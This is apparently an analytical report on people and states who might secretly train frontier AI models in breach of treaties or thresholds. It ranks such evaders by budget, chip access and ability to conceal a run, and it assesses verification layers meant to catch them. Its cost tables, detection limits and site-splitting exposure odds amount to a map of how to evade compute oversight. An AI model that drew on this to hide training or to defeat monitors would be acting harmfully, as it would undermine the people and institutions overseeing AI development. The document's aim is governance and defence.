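A company whose weights have been stolen considers the theft hostile whichever country the thief was in. Training a model, by contrast, is ordinary business, and hiding it is an offence only where a rule requires disclosure or forbids the training. If the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted came into force, a company already training a model like DeepSeek-V3 in private would become an evader even though its abilities had not changed.

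An overseer could still rank actors by ability. RAND's levels do not depend on whether an operation is legal, and an overseer could similarly ask who can perform 10^24 FLOP unnoticed before deciding whom the rule should cover. The answer would depend partly on the law, however, because a regulator who can demand electricity bills and cloud records will notice runs that a regulator without those powers would miss. The same company might therefore be able to hide a run in one country but not in another.

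Most training is legal, which also makes an overseer's findings harder to interpret. An unexplained copy of a company's weights on a stranger's server is strong evidence of theft, but an overseer who finds a large training run has to compare it with what the operator has declared to judge whether it is suspicious. Kimpson and colleagues could treat training as suspicious only because the operator in their simulation claimed to be doing something else.

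Errors therefore fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. If a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate produced a separate result every five minutes, it would wrongly flag an honest data centre nearly three times a day. An overseer would have to combine many observations, as Kimpson and colleagues did in their day-long test, before acting. In cyber security, by contrast, a false alarm usually takes up some of the defender's own staff time and does not start a dispute with another company or government.

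### A defence can be graded by the tier it stops

The equivalent of RAND's security levels for compute oversight would be, for instance, one set of checks that stopped everyone up to tier 3 and a stronger set that also stopped tier 4.

Some checks do seem to separate evaders by ability. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) judges that capping the bandwidth available to AI sites and monitoring internet traffic would probably both be ineffective, because developers with enough determination and technical skill could evade them too easily. It has more confidence in chip tracking, whistleblowing programmes, limits on the memory and compute of unregistered hardware, and traditional intelligence and police work.

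Whistleblowing, though, might expose a powerful actor and miss a weak one. A company with 300 people on a secret project has 300 potential informants, while someone running a small cluster alone has none. A government with 300 people on a similar project may be able to frighten them into silence. If the overseer put the lone owner in tier 1, the company in tier 3 and the government in tier 4, a good whistleblowing programme might stop only the company.

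*Beyond Training* gives a fuller assessment of 20 oversight mechanisms. It finds that 15 already have commercial products, so someone could deploy them today, assuming the operator follows procedures and supplies honest data. It also rates how well all 20 would work against each of its 12 combinations of resources and role. Each of the 240 ratings is "adequate", "partial", "inadequate" or "not applicable". "Not applicable" does not fit a tier system, because a mechanism that does not apply to fine-tuners will not stop even the weakest of them.

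An overseer could grade complete systems, as RAND does, by combining checks until they covered every role at a given tier. This seems the best way to preserve the premise. It would be harder than in cyber security, where developers install defences at their own sites, because an overseer needs access to someone else's. The overseer would also need to test the combination against people trying to beat it.

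Even then, one grade might not be enough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company may reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its research insights at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. Similarly, an overseer could be ready for strong evaders who rent chips but have almost no defence against weak evaders who own them.

### RAND's move from weights to know-how

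Security analysts have adapted attacker rankings to new subjects before. In the closest precedent, published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights may exist in code, in documents, in a conversation or only in a researcher's head.

The new framework keeps the five operational capacity levels word for word, along with the nine attack categories and all 38 original attack vectors. It adds six vectors, including surveillance from inside or outside the building, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, coaxing information out of staff, and the risk from former employees. Most of the six are of little use for stealing a huge file of weights, but they are enough to steal an idea.

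RAND consulted 20 experts, half at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half remotely, and interviewed eight people at greater length. The experts judged whether each attack was feasible at each level, and RAND combined their yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5. A high score may therefore mean that most experts thought the attack was possible, even if they didn't think it was easy.

Several attacks were feasible even for OC1 amateurs, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, tricking staff, learning from former employees and tampering with shared software components. RAND explains that these attacks need little technical sophistication and succeed mainly because of the defender's human and procedural failures. The ranking therefore separates attackers less well than it does for weights. It still separates them where an attack needs physical access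 or influence over a manufacturer. The experts thought that compromising the hardware supply chain would be much harder for OC1 and OC2.

Careless talk would have the opposite effect in compute evasion, because the evader is the one keeping a secret. An engineer who mentions an undeclared training run at a conference helps the overseer, and this could happen whether the employer's budget is $1 million or $1 billion.

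The move also meant that being able to steal something no longer implied being able to use it. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can run the model immediately, given some chips, but someone who steals an insight may be able to improve several generations of models only if they have the means to train them. The OC levels do not record whether an attacker has those means. An OC5 intelligence service might steal an excellent training method and be unable to use it, although it could pass the method to a company that can. For compute evasion, whether an actor has the means to train models would be the most important part of the ranking.

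Between RAND's two reports, the defences changed more than the ranking did. The first report considered five settings in which a company might keep weights, such as training and internal use. The new report drops this approach because insights are in too many places at once. Its main principle is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. A secretive evader could organise its staff the same way, so an overseer should not assume that everyone working on a hidden run knows its purpose.

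### From operations to the people behind them

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply RAND's levels to attackers instead of operations. They define an OC3 actor, for example, as one who would carry out operations of at most OC3. They needed such a label for nine scenarios, which run from OC1 phishing to OC5 espionage, in order to estimate how much AI adds to the harm from each. Their model multiplies four quantities:

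expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

The model estimates the probability of success by dividing an attack into as many as 14 stages, taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods. In the model, the attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the overall chance is the product of the probabilities of success at each stage, given success at the one before. Five stages with an 80% chance each would give an overall chance of about 33%.

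A tier number covers little of the formula. It may help estimate the probability of success, but an analyst still has to find out how many such actors there are, how often they try and what they would gain. Some statistics on this exist for cyber crime, although Murray and colleagues complain that attackers publish very little and victims often say nothing. An overseer of frontier-scale training, by contrast, would be dealing with a handful of capable actors, some of whom might attempt one hidden run in several years.

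The change from operations to actors made the levels easier to use but lost some detail. None of the nine scenarios includes an insider, so the OC3 actors are all outside criminal groups. The model is also a poor fit for criminals who specialise. In one scenario, an OC2 broker steals login details and sells them to other criminals, and much of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses them for ransomware. Murray and colleagues could only approximate that last step, and they suggest joining several models in future. Compute evasion could involve a similar division of labour. A smuggler who supplies the chips and a developer who trains on them might each look harmless when ranked separately.

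An attacker's level did not predict how much AI would help. The models available in autumn 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was greatest for OC1 phishing, with no clear pattern at higher levels. These results are tentative. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, and language models simulating experts did so for the other eight. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts predicted a much smaller increase in harm than the human experts did. The estimated harm fell for OC5 espionage, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to how the language models expressed uncertainty.

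### Nuclear adversaries without nuclear attacks

RAND had to describe attackers with almost no attacks to study when it examined threats to American nuclear programmes in the 1970s. DeLeon, Jenkins and colleagues (1978), in *Attributes of Potential Criminal Adversaries of U.S. Nuclear Programs*, found few incidents at nuclear facilities, so they chose five kinds of comparable act: major robberies and burglaries, terrorist assaults, commando raids, industrial sabotage and symbolic bombings. They compared the offenders' aims, planning, equipment and transport, and how long each action took. Fine, in *Attributes of Potential Adversaries to U.S. Nuclear Programs*, summarised the data for Sandia, which had commissioned the research. At that stage RAND had collected nearly 200 incidents, including 46 robberies and burglaries, 32 terrorist assaults and 108 bombings. They gave these typical profiles:

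| Type of crime | People | Criminal and military skill | Dedication (willingness to take risks) | Inside help | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 3–6 | Medium | Medium | Information | Medium |
| Burglary | 2–4 | High | Medium | Information | High |
| Terrorist assault | 3–6 | Medium | High | None | High |
| Bombing | 1–2 | Medium | Low | None | Medium |

No profile is high in everything. Burglars had the most skill but were likely to abandon a job that became too dangerous, while terrorists had only moderate skill but would risk death. Fine also combined the highest values from different incidents into a worst case of 12 to 20 people with great skill, dedication and inside help. He called this group artificial because no incident in the data had shown such a combination, and he expected it to be extremely rare outside state-sponsored operations in wartime. An overseer could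 construct a similarly artificial evader by combining the chips of the largest cloud company with the secrecy of the best intelligence service. A state might one day build such a programme, but it would be a poor guide to the typical evader.

Using ordinary crimes in place of the missing nuclear attacks kept the traits that matter in many kinds of offence, such as planning and inside help, but its value depends on RAND's judgement that the crimes were similar. It could not show how likely a nuclear attack was, and Fine warned readers not to treat the profiles as a description of the actual threat. The profiles also did not explain why anyone would attempt a nuclear attack. A later RAND study, *Motivations and Possible Actions of Potential Criminal Adversaries of US Nuclear Programs* (Bass, Jenkins and colleagues, 1980), found plausible motives for political terrorists, anti-nuclear extremists,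 professional criminals and frustrated employees, among others.

An overseer who wanted to study compute evaders in this way could look at embezzlement, sanctions-breaking or cheating on arms treaties. These cases would be biased differently from RAND's. Almost all the robberies and burglaries in RAND's collection had succeeded, and Fine noted that information about failures was hard to obtain. A collection of known evaders would consist mostly of those who had failed, because a successful hidden training run, unlike a bank robbery, leaves nothing missing for a victim to notice.

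## Compute and money: what each budget can train

Money is the easiest of an evader's resources to measure, because computing has a market price. Cloud providers rent chips by the hour, and an overseer can use the hourly price to calculate the cost of a training run of any size. RAND's budgets for hacking operations are also in dollars, so the overseer can compare them with training costs.

### The cost of a training run

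The basic calculation is:

cost = training FLOP / (chip speed × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed here means peak speed. Utilisation is the share of that peak that chips reach during training, which is less than all of it because they spend part of their time waiting for data. The division gives chip-seconds, and dividing by 3,600 converts these to chip-hours.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would set its ban on training at 10^24 FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, so a run of that size needs 2.5×10^9 chip-seconds, or about 694,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $1.4 million. Cost rises in proportion to FLOP, so a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $14 million and a 10^26 FLOP run about $140 million.

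Two dollars an hour is on the low side for an H100 in late 2026. The implied rental price was $2.95 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The price for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip that is roughly 2.25 times as fast, was $9.52.

| Training run | H100-hours needed | H100 at $2 an hour | H100 at $2.95 | B200 at $9.52 |
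|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.69 million | $1.4 million | $2.0 million | $2.9 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million | $20 million | $29 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $140 million | $205 million | $294 million |

At these prices, an evader who cared only about cost would rent the older chip. But reported rental prices vary widely by source. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October one index of H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The gap is wider for the B200. An index from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, described in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, put the price at $3.68 in April, which would lower the cost of 10^24 FLOP to $1.1 million. The difference from November's $9.52 may partly reflect a real price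 rise and partly how each index is built.

The other inputs are uncertain too. Epoch AI assumes 30% utilisation for one of the largest data centres, and using that assumption here would raise every figure in the table by a third. But many recent chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, which could nearly halve the cost. The results are best read as correct to within about a factor of two.

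### RAND's budgets beside the thresholds

The formula also converts a budget into training compute. At $2.95 an hour, one dollar rents about 4.9×10^17 FLOP, so each of RAND's budget ceilings limits how large a training run an attacker can afford.

| Level | Budget ceiling | Largest run it would rent | Thresholds within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | 5×10^20 FLOP | None |
| OC2 | $10,000 | 5×10^21 FLOP | None |
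| OC3 | $1 million | 5×10^23 FLOP | 10^22 (draft treaty: approval and monitoring) |
| OC4 | $10 million | 5×10^24 FLOP | 10^24 (draft treaty: ban) |
| OC5 | $1 billion | 5×10^26 FLOP | 10^25 (EU) and 10^26 (California) |

An OC3 budget buys half the compute needed to reach the treaty's ban, and an OC4 budget buys half the compute needed to reach the European threshold. The cost estimates are uncertain by about a factor of two, so neither result is reliable. If an OC3 budget were spent on 8-bit training at 40% utilisation, it would buy almost exactly 10^24 FLOP. A treaty body would therefore be safer assuming that a well-run $1 million operation could afford a banned run.

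The results for the other levels are more robust. No plausible change in prices would let an OC1 or OC2 budget reach 10^24 FLOP, which costs at least a hundred times an OC2 budget. A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, would cost just under $7 million, so an OC4 budget could cover it. Breaking the training cap of 10^27 FLOP that Aguirre proposed would cost about $2 billion, which exceeds even an OC5 budget.

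RAND's steps are also badly spaced for this purpose. The ceiling rises a hundredfold between OC4 and OC5, and both the European and the Californian thresholds fall in that gap. A company with $25 million for a hidden run and a government with $900 million would both be in OC5, although the government could train a model 36 times larger. RAND chose its budgets to describe hacking teams, so there is little reason to expect them to separate developers well. An overseer who wanted a money scale would do better to set the steps at the cost of reaching each threshold.

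### Staff, failures and the price of owning chips

Rental bills don't include staff costs. An OC4 budget would barely pay the 100-person team assumed at that level, but a training run can use a smaller team. If ten engineers each earn $300,000 a year and spend six months on a 10^24 run, their salaries add $1.5 million to a rental bill of $2 million. A hundred such engineers working for a year on a 10^26 run would cost $30 million, about 15% of the rental bill. Staff costs therefore matter most to evaders with small budgets.

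Hardware also fails during training. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, or one for every 50,000 chip-hours, according to figures in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. At that rate, a 10^24 run would have about 14 failures and a 10^26 run about 1,400. Most waste little compute, because developers save their progress and restart. Runs that fail for scientific reasons and the experiments before a successful run are more expensive. If together they used as much compute as the final run, the rental bill would double. Including staff, the total would be $5.6 million for a 10^24 run and about $440 million for a 10^26 run, which OC4 and OC5 could still pay.

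Buying chips changes the answer much more. An H100 costs about $25,000, or roughly $50,000 with the servers, networking and other equipment it needs. That equals nearly two years' rent at $2.95 an hour. The cost of a training run on purchased chips depends on the run's length, because finishing sooner takes more chips.

How long would an evader be willing to wait? *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses a formula from earlier work at Epoch AI for the longest run that makes sense:

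longest run in years = 1 / (growth of hardware efficiency + growth of algorithmic efficiency + growth of spending)

The limit on training time assumes that a very slow run is a waste, because a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake it. Each growth rate is continuous, calculated as the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. With today's multiples (1.37 for hardware, 3 for algorithms and 3.5 for spending), the rates add up to 2.67, which gives a limit of about four and a half months. Under a treaty that slowed progress, the paper assumes multiples of 1.06, 1.5 and 1.03, which raise the limit to two years.

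A buyer who wants 10^24 FLOP in four and a half months has to spend about $11 million on hardware, while one who can wait two years needs only $2 million. A treaty that slowed AI progress would therefore make a purchased run more than five times cheaper, because the evader would no longer be racing anyone and could take the full two years. The evader would also have to avoid discovery for much longer, and RAND's OC4 operation lasts only a year. But a one-year run would cost about $4 million in hardware, which is well within OC4's budget.

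Spreading a run over many sites also raises its cost. The same paper estimates that hardware below the strictest proposed registration limit would cost about $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26, so a $1 billion operation at the top cyber level could not reach the 10^26 threshold. In one large cluster, ten times the FLOP costs ten times as much. Here, going from 10^24 to 10^25 costs 19 times as much, and going from 10^25 to 10^26 costs more than 120 times as much, because training becomes less efficient as sites are added. Epoch AI's rough extrapolation from experiments with eight sites suggests that training across 10,000 sites would need six times the FLOP of a single cluster to produce an equally good model.

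The $3.8 billion figure is the least certain of the three because it is extrapolated a very long way from the results of small experiments. The paper estimates that this money would buy the evader a model only about as good as one from an efficient run of 2×10^25 FLOP in a single cluster.

| How the evader gets the compute | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents H100s at $2.95 an hour | $2.0 million (OC4) | $20 million (OC5) | $205 million (OC5) |
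| Buys chips and trains for 4.5 months | $11 million (just above OC4) | $107 million (OC5) | $1.1 billion (just above OC5) |
| Buys chips and trains for two years | $2.0 million (OC4) | $20 million (OC5) | $197 million (OC5) |
| Buys hardware below the registration limit | $1.6 million (OC4) | $31 million (OC5) | $3.8 billion (beyond OC5) |

The purchase figures leave out electricity and staff, and the levels in brackets refer only to RAND's budgets, not to its limits on time.

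### Money without chips, and chips without money

All of this assumes that chips are available to buy or rent, and in early 2026 they often were not. SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip. When the firm looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, but paying more could not increase the number of chips in existence.

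Another obstacle is that most large providers prefer to rent for at least a year, and they commonly ask for a quarter of the money in advance. A customer who wanted 10^24 FLOP in 90 days but had to sign for a year at $2.35 per chip-hour would pay $6.6 million, over three times the simple rental estimate. The remaining nine months would be wasted unless the customer found another use for the chips.

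By late November the shortage seemed to be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported sudden excess supply, although EconoTimes' figures for the same period showed H100, H200 and B200 prices all rising. An overseer who judged in March that a rich actor could not find enough chips would have had to reassess that judgment eight months later.

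Export controls can keep chips from a rich buyer even when plenty are for sale elsewhere. EconoTimes reported in late November that American limits on advanced computing might delay new models from the Chinese companies Z.AI and Moonshot AI, Moonshot's by six months or more. It also reported that filings in China linked a Shanghai site to a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips that secured a $14 million loan. Such a rack, with 72 chips, costs about $5 million, according to a Data Gravity estimate cited by the technology firm IntuitionLabs. If the lender had no other security, the rack was worth far more in Shanghai than its ordinary price.

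Some actors have the opposite problem. A cloud company that borrowed to build its data centres may have thousands of chips and very little spare cash. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had no need to buy the computers it used, because members of the public lent them. At its peak, it performed 2.4×10^18 operations per second. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that speed could complete 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the European threshold. An actor profile based on Folding@home's budget would have missed this entirely. (The project also had to advertise for volunteers, which an evader could hardly do.)

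Few organisations have both the money and the chips for the largest training runs. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz estimate that around a dozen companies have enough data centres for frontier training, even if a run could use several sites. Far more companies and governments could raise $1 billion. A ranking by money alone would fill its top level with actors who could not start a frontier run this year, so money and compute need separate scores. An evader's largest possible run is the smaller of the compute it can afford and the compute it can obtain.

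### What a run costs someone who already owns the chips

RAND's budgets exclude the infrastructure that attackers already have, which is why one more attack costs a state so little. The equivalent for compute is a stock of chips that an actor bought for another purpose.

Such an actor pays for electricity, maintenance and staff, but not for the hardware. Data Gravity estimates that running a GB300 rack costs $240,000 to $410,000 a year, or $0.38 to $0.65 per chip-hour. If these chips are as fast as the B200, running costs come to $120,000–$200,000 for 10^24 FLOP, $1.2–$2.0 million for 10^25 and $12–$20 million for 10^26. These costs are at most about a tenth of the H100 rental figures. In RAND's terms, an OC3 budget could cover a run that breaks the draft treaty, and an OC4 budget could cover one that exceeds the European threshold.

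An owner who diverts chips to a hidden run gives up whatever else the chips would have done, so the comparison with hacking tools is not exact. Each hour costs a cloud company the market rent if it could have rented the chips out, but only power and upkeep if they would have stood idle. The owner's cost therefore lies somewhere between these two amounts and falls when demand is weak. Last spring, a cloud company with spare chips could have found a paying customer almost at once, but if The Information's report of a recent glut is right, the same company might now give up very little by using them for a secret run.

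For large owners, cash hardly matters. Their limit is the size of the stock and how much of it they can spare:

training FLOP = number of chips × chip speed × utilisation × share diverted × seconds

The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI (2026). At 40% utilisation, the site would pass 10^26 FLOP in less than two days. One per cent of its chips could pass 10^24 FLOP in two days, 10^25 in 19 days and 10^26 in a little over six months. An overseer who looked only for unusual spending would see a small part of a very large company's ordinary costs, because there would be no purchase or rental contract to find.

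The count should include old chips too. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the same price they had agreed two or three years before, which they would not do if the chips were no longer useful. A government might not need its own chips, because it could order a domestic company to hand over capacity. For both kinds of actor, the chips they can access are a much better guide to what they can train than the budget for one project.

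### How quickly the scale moves

Any table that matches dollars to FLOP needs a date. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. If the rental price of compute fell at the corresponding rate, the cost of 10^24 FLOP would drop from $2.0 million to about $1.4 million in a year and reach OC3's $1 million ceiling in a little under two years. The cost of 10^25 FLOP would reach OC4's ceiling at the same time.

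GPU rental prices have stopped falling lately. SemiAnalysis' index for the H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, but was $2.80 in March 2026, and EconoTimes' figure for November was slightly higher. At these prices, 10^24 FLOP cost about $4.6 million in late 2023 and $1.9 million in mid-2025, and then stopped getting cheaper. Newer chips have not made renting cheaper. Sarı (2026) found in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* that the median on-demand price of the latest generation rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although the chips and providers on the list changed over that time. The long-run trend is probably still downwards, but a shortage can interrupt it for a year or more.

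Better algorithms have a larger effect, and it is of a different kind. They do not make 10^25 FLOP any cheaper. They reduce the FLOP that a developer needs to reach a given capability, by a factor of about three a year in the estimate that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses. (The nine-month doubling mentioned earlier is equivalent to a factor of 2.5.)

If a model takes 10^25 FLOP and $20 million to train today, an equally capable model would need about 3.3×10^24 FLOP a year from now. It would cost just under $7 million at today's rental prices, or about $4.6 million if chips also became 49% more cost-effective. After two years of both trends, the cost would be roughly $1 million. A capability that now needs an OC5 budget would therefore come within OC4's budget in about six months and OC3's in two years. The compute needed would also fall below the European threshold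 of 10^25 FLOP within months, so a developer could train the model openly in Europe without the duties that apply at that threshold.

A strict treaty would slow this down. If hardware improves by 6% a year and algorithms by 50%, as the paper assumes, the same model would still cost about $13 million after one year, and its cost would take six or seven years to fall to $1 million. So how long the scale remains useful depends partly on whether the treaty can restrain research as well as training.

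AI prices in the news can be a poor guide to what a budget can train. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year, but that is the cost of running finished models. Training can become more expensive over the same period. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that chip rents had risen during the year while the prices AI companies charge for use had fallen sharply, partly because of a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheap access may also weaken one motive for evasion, since few people will secretly train a model if they can lawfully buy access to an equivalent one for a few dollars.

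Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given capability over time. The performance effect is that each actor can train a better model with the same money. They illustrate how the two interact with three hypothetical groups: large investors, who push the frontier; secondary actors, such as companies on a limited budget; and compute-limited actors, such as individuals and academics. The large investors reach a new capability first. The others reach it later, in order of wealth, and by then the large investors have usually moved on to something better.

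Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing, which would be an OC4 budget. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price, well within an OC3 budget.

Under the performance effect, the ranking of evaders can stay the same while every level becomes more capable, and the gap between levels may also widen. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. An evader with a fixed $1 billion gains only the 49% a year from better chips, so its largest run would shrink relative to the frontier by a factor of more than three each year. If the worry is that an evader will overtake everyone else, a fixed budget becomes less threatening. If the worry is a particular capability that causes harm whoever has it, the access effect matters more, and the list of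 actors to watch only gets longer.

Pilz and colleagues assume, among other simplifications, that everyone has the same access to better methods and that investment stays constant. Leading companies keep some of their methods secret, which would delay the access effect for outsiders. Smaller actors can catch up completely with large investors on tasks that have a performance ceiling, beyond which more compute brings no practical benefit.

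Some capabilities have never been expensive to train. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP. That much compute now costs around $200, which even OC1's amateur could afford. Executive Order 14110 allowed for this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A run of that size now costs about $200,000, a tenth of the cost of breaking the draft treaty's ban.

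## Concealment: why larger operations are harder to hide

An evader with more money can train a larger model, but a larger run needs more chips, more electricity and usually more people, any of which can reveal it. A ranking of evaders therefore also needs a scale for concealment, which is an actor's ability to stop the overseer from noticing or recognising an operation of a given size. The scale must include size because an actor that can easily hide 100 chips may be unable to hide 100,000.

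### What grows with the chips

Power is the easiest trace to calculate. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts (MW), according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which is more than the power used by 80,000 households. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what smaller sites would look like from outside. The table combines their findings with estimates of how often hardware would fail at the rate Meta recorded and how long a training run would take at 40% utilisation.

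| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Hardware failures | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | One every three weeks | 10 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | One every two days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Five a day | 3 days | 10 months |
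| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Much more of the same | 48 a day | 7 hours | 1 month |

Large data centres are easier to spot in satellite images because of their cooling equipment. A 10 MW facility needs about 2,000 square metres of floor, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out. The equipment at a 1 MW facility is unremarkable, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100s, but this estimate is based on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

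Reaching 10^26 FLOP at one site within a year takes about 8,000 H100s, which is close to that limit. Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes 1,000 H100s one month. Satellites are therefore much better suited to enforcing a threshold like California's than to enforcing the draft treaty's ban.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 MW. Even a steady 10 MW load could belong to a smelter, a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have counted.

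Sales records cover more of the world's chips than satellites do. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If each were as fast as an H100, an actor who had all of them could perform 10^26 FLOP in three days. The chips are presumably scattered among many owners, so the largest hidden cluster is probably smaller than this upper limit of a million.

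The number of people who know about a training run grows less regularly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI listed 85 core contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 222 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind listed 712 for Gemini. Llama 3's largest model used less than twice GPT-4's estimated compute but had 2.6 times as many core contributors, though the companies define the term differently. These counts leave out some of the people who might notice a hidden cluster, such as builders, maintenance crews, suppliers, accountants and lawyers. AI could reduce the number of engineers a run needs, but someone would still have to replace failed hardware.

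Payments grow roughly in line with compute if the evader buys or rents chips, and hardly at all if it already owns them. Renting also leaves a record with the cloud provider. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training. These companies know who pays, and they already record which chips a customer reserves, for how long, how much data moves between machines and how much energy the machines use, all without looking at the customer's code or data. But Kryś and colleagues think a run divided among several providers will be hard to spot unless the providers share information. Seferis and Fist consider sharing technically easy but politically difficult, because it would need agreement between jurisdictions such as the United States, the EU and China.

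### Ten checks and six layers

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to look for these traces and groups them by the cooperation they require. A government can use five of them without the suspected country's consent: satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three others are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two need chips that report their location or use.

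Most of these methods have precedents outside AI. American law gives people who report securities violations 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and in 2016 three whistleblowers shared $83 million after exposing misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch. In the early 2010s, a bank's report of a suspicious transaction led investigators to uncover a bribery scheme and seize more than $100 million. Inspections have usually been rarer. The New START nuclear treaty allowed 18 a year. At that pace, an inspectorate would need almost 19 years to visit even 335 large data centres once, so it would need other evidence to choose which to visit.

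Baker and colleagues ask how an overseer might combine checks so that one failure does not ruin the whole system. They consider the use of thousands of AI chips over several months and propose six layers:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
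- national intelligence work

Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance alone. If every layer had an independent 30% chance of catching a violation, the six together would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.7^6). But the technical layers need years of research and testing before anyone could trust them against a determined state. An overseer who had to start now would have only the three layers that depend on people, which together would have a 66% chance of catching a violation.

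Those three are not fully independent either, because a loyal, frightened workforce weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. Baker and colleagues also warn that a cheat will target the weakest part of the system. For example, the sensor layer depends on tracking chips from the factory onwards to deal with undeclared data centres, so that few chips can go missing.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite imagery as a supplement to the six layers because a determined evader could defeat it. The imagery is still useful if defeating it forces the evader to hire more contractors, any of whom might talk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends it as an independent check on building permits and companies' own publications.

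### How the number of sites changes the odds

An evader can avoid having one conspicuous building by spreading the chips over many small ones, but then any of them may give the operation away. If each site has an independent chance p of exposing the whole operation, the chance that n sites expose it is:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates how many sites an evader would need if each site stayed below the draft treaty's registration threshold and the evader otherwise cared only about cost. Nobody has measured p, so the table uses two illustrative values.

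| Training compute | Sites | Exposure if p = 1% | Exposure if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 3.3×10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 10^25 | 34 | 29% | 3% |
| 2.1×10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | 64% | 10% |
| 3.8×10^25 (Llama 3.1) | 625 | 99.8% | 46% |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | Practically 100% | 99% |

A training run on the scale of Llama 3.1 uses less than four times the compute of a 10^25 FLOP run but needs eighteen times as many sites, because spreading a run across sites makes it less efficient. At p = 1%, a run that breaks the treaty's ban will probably escape detection, while one on the scale of Llama 3.1 will almost certainly be detected.

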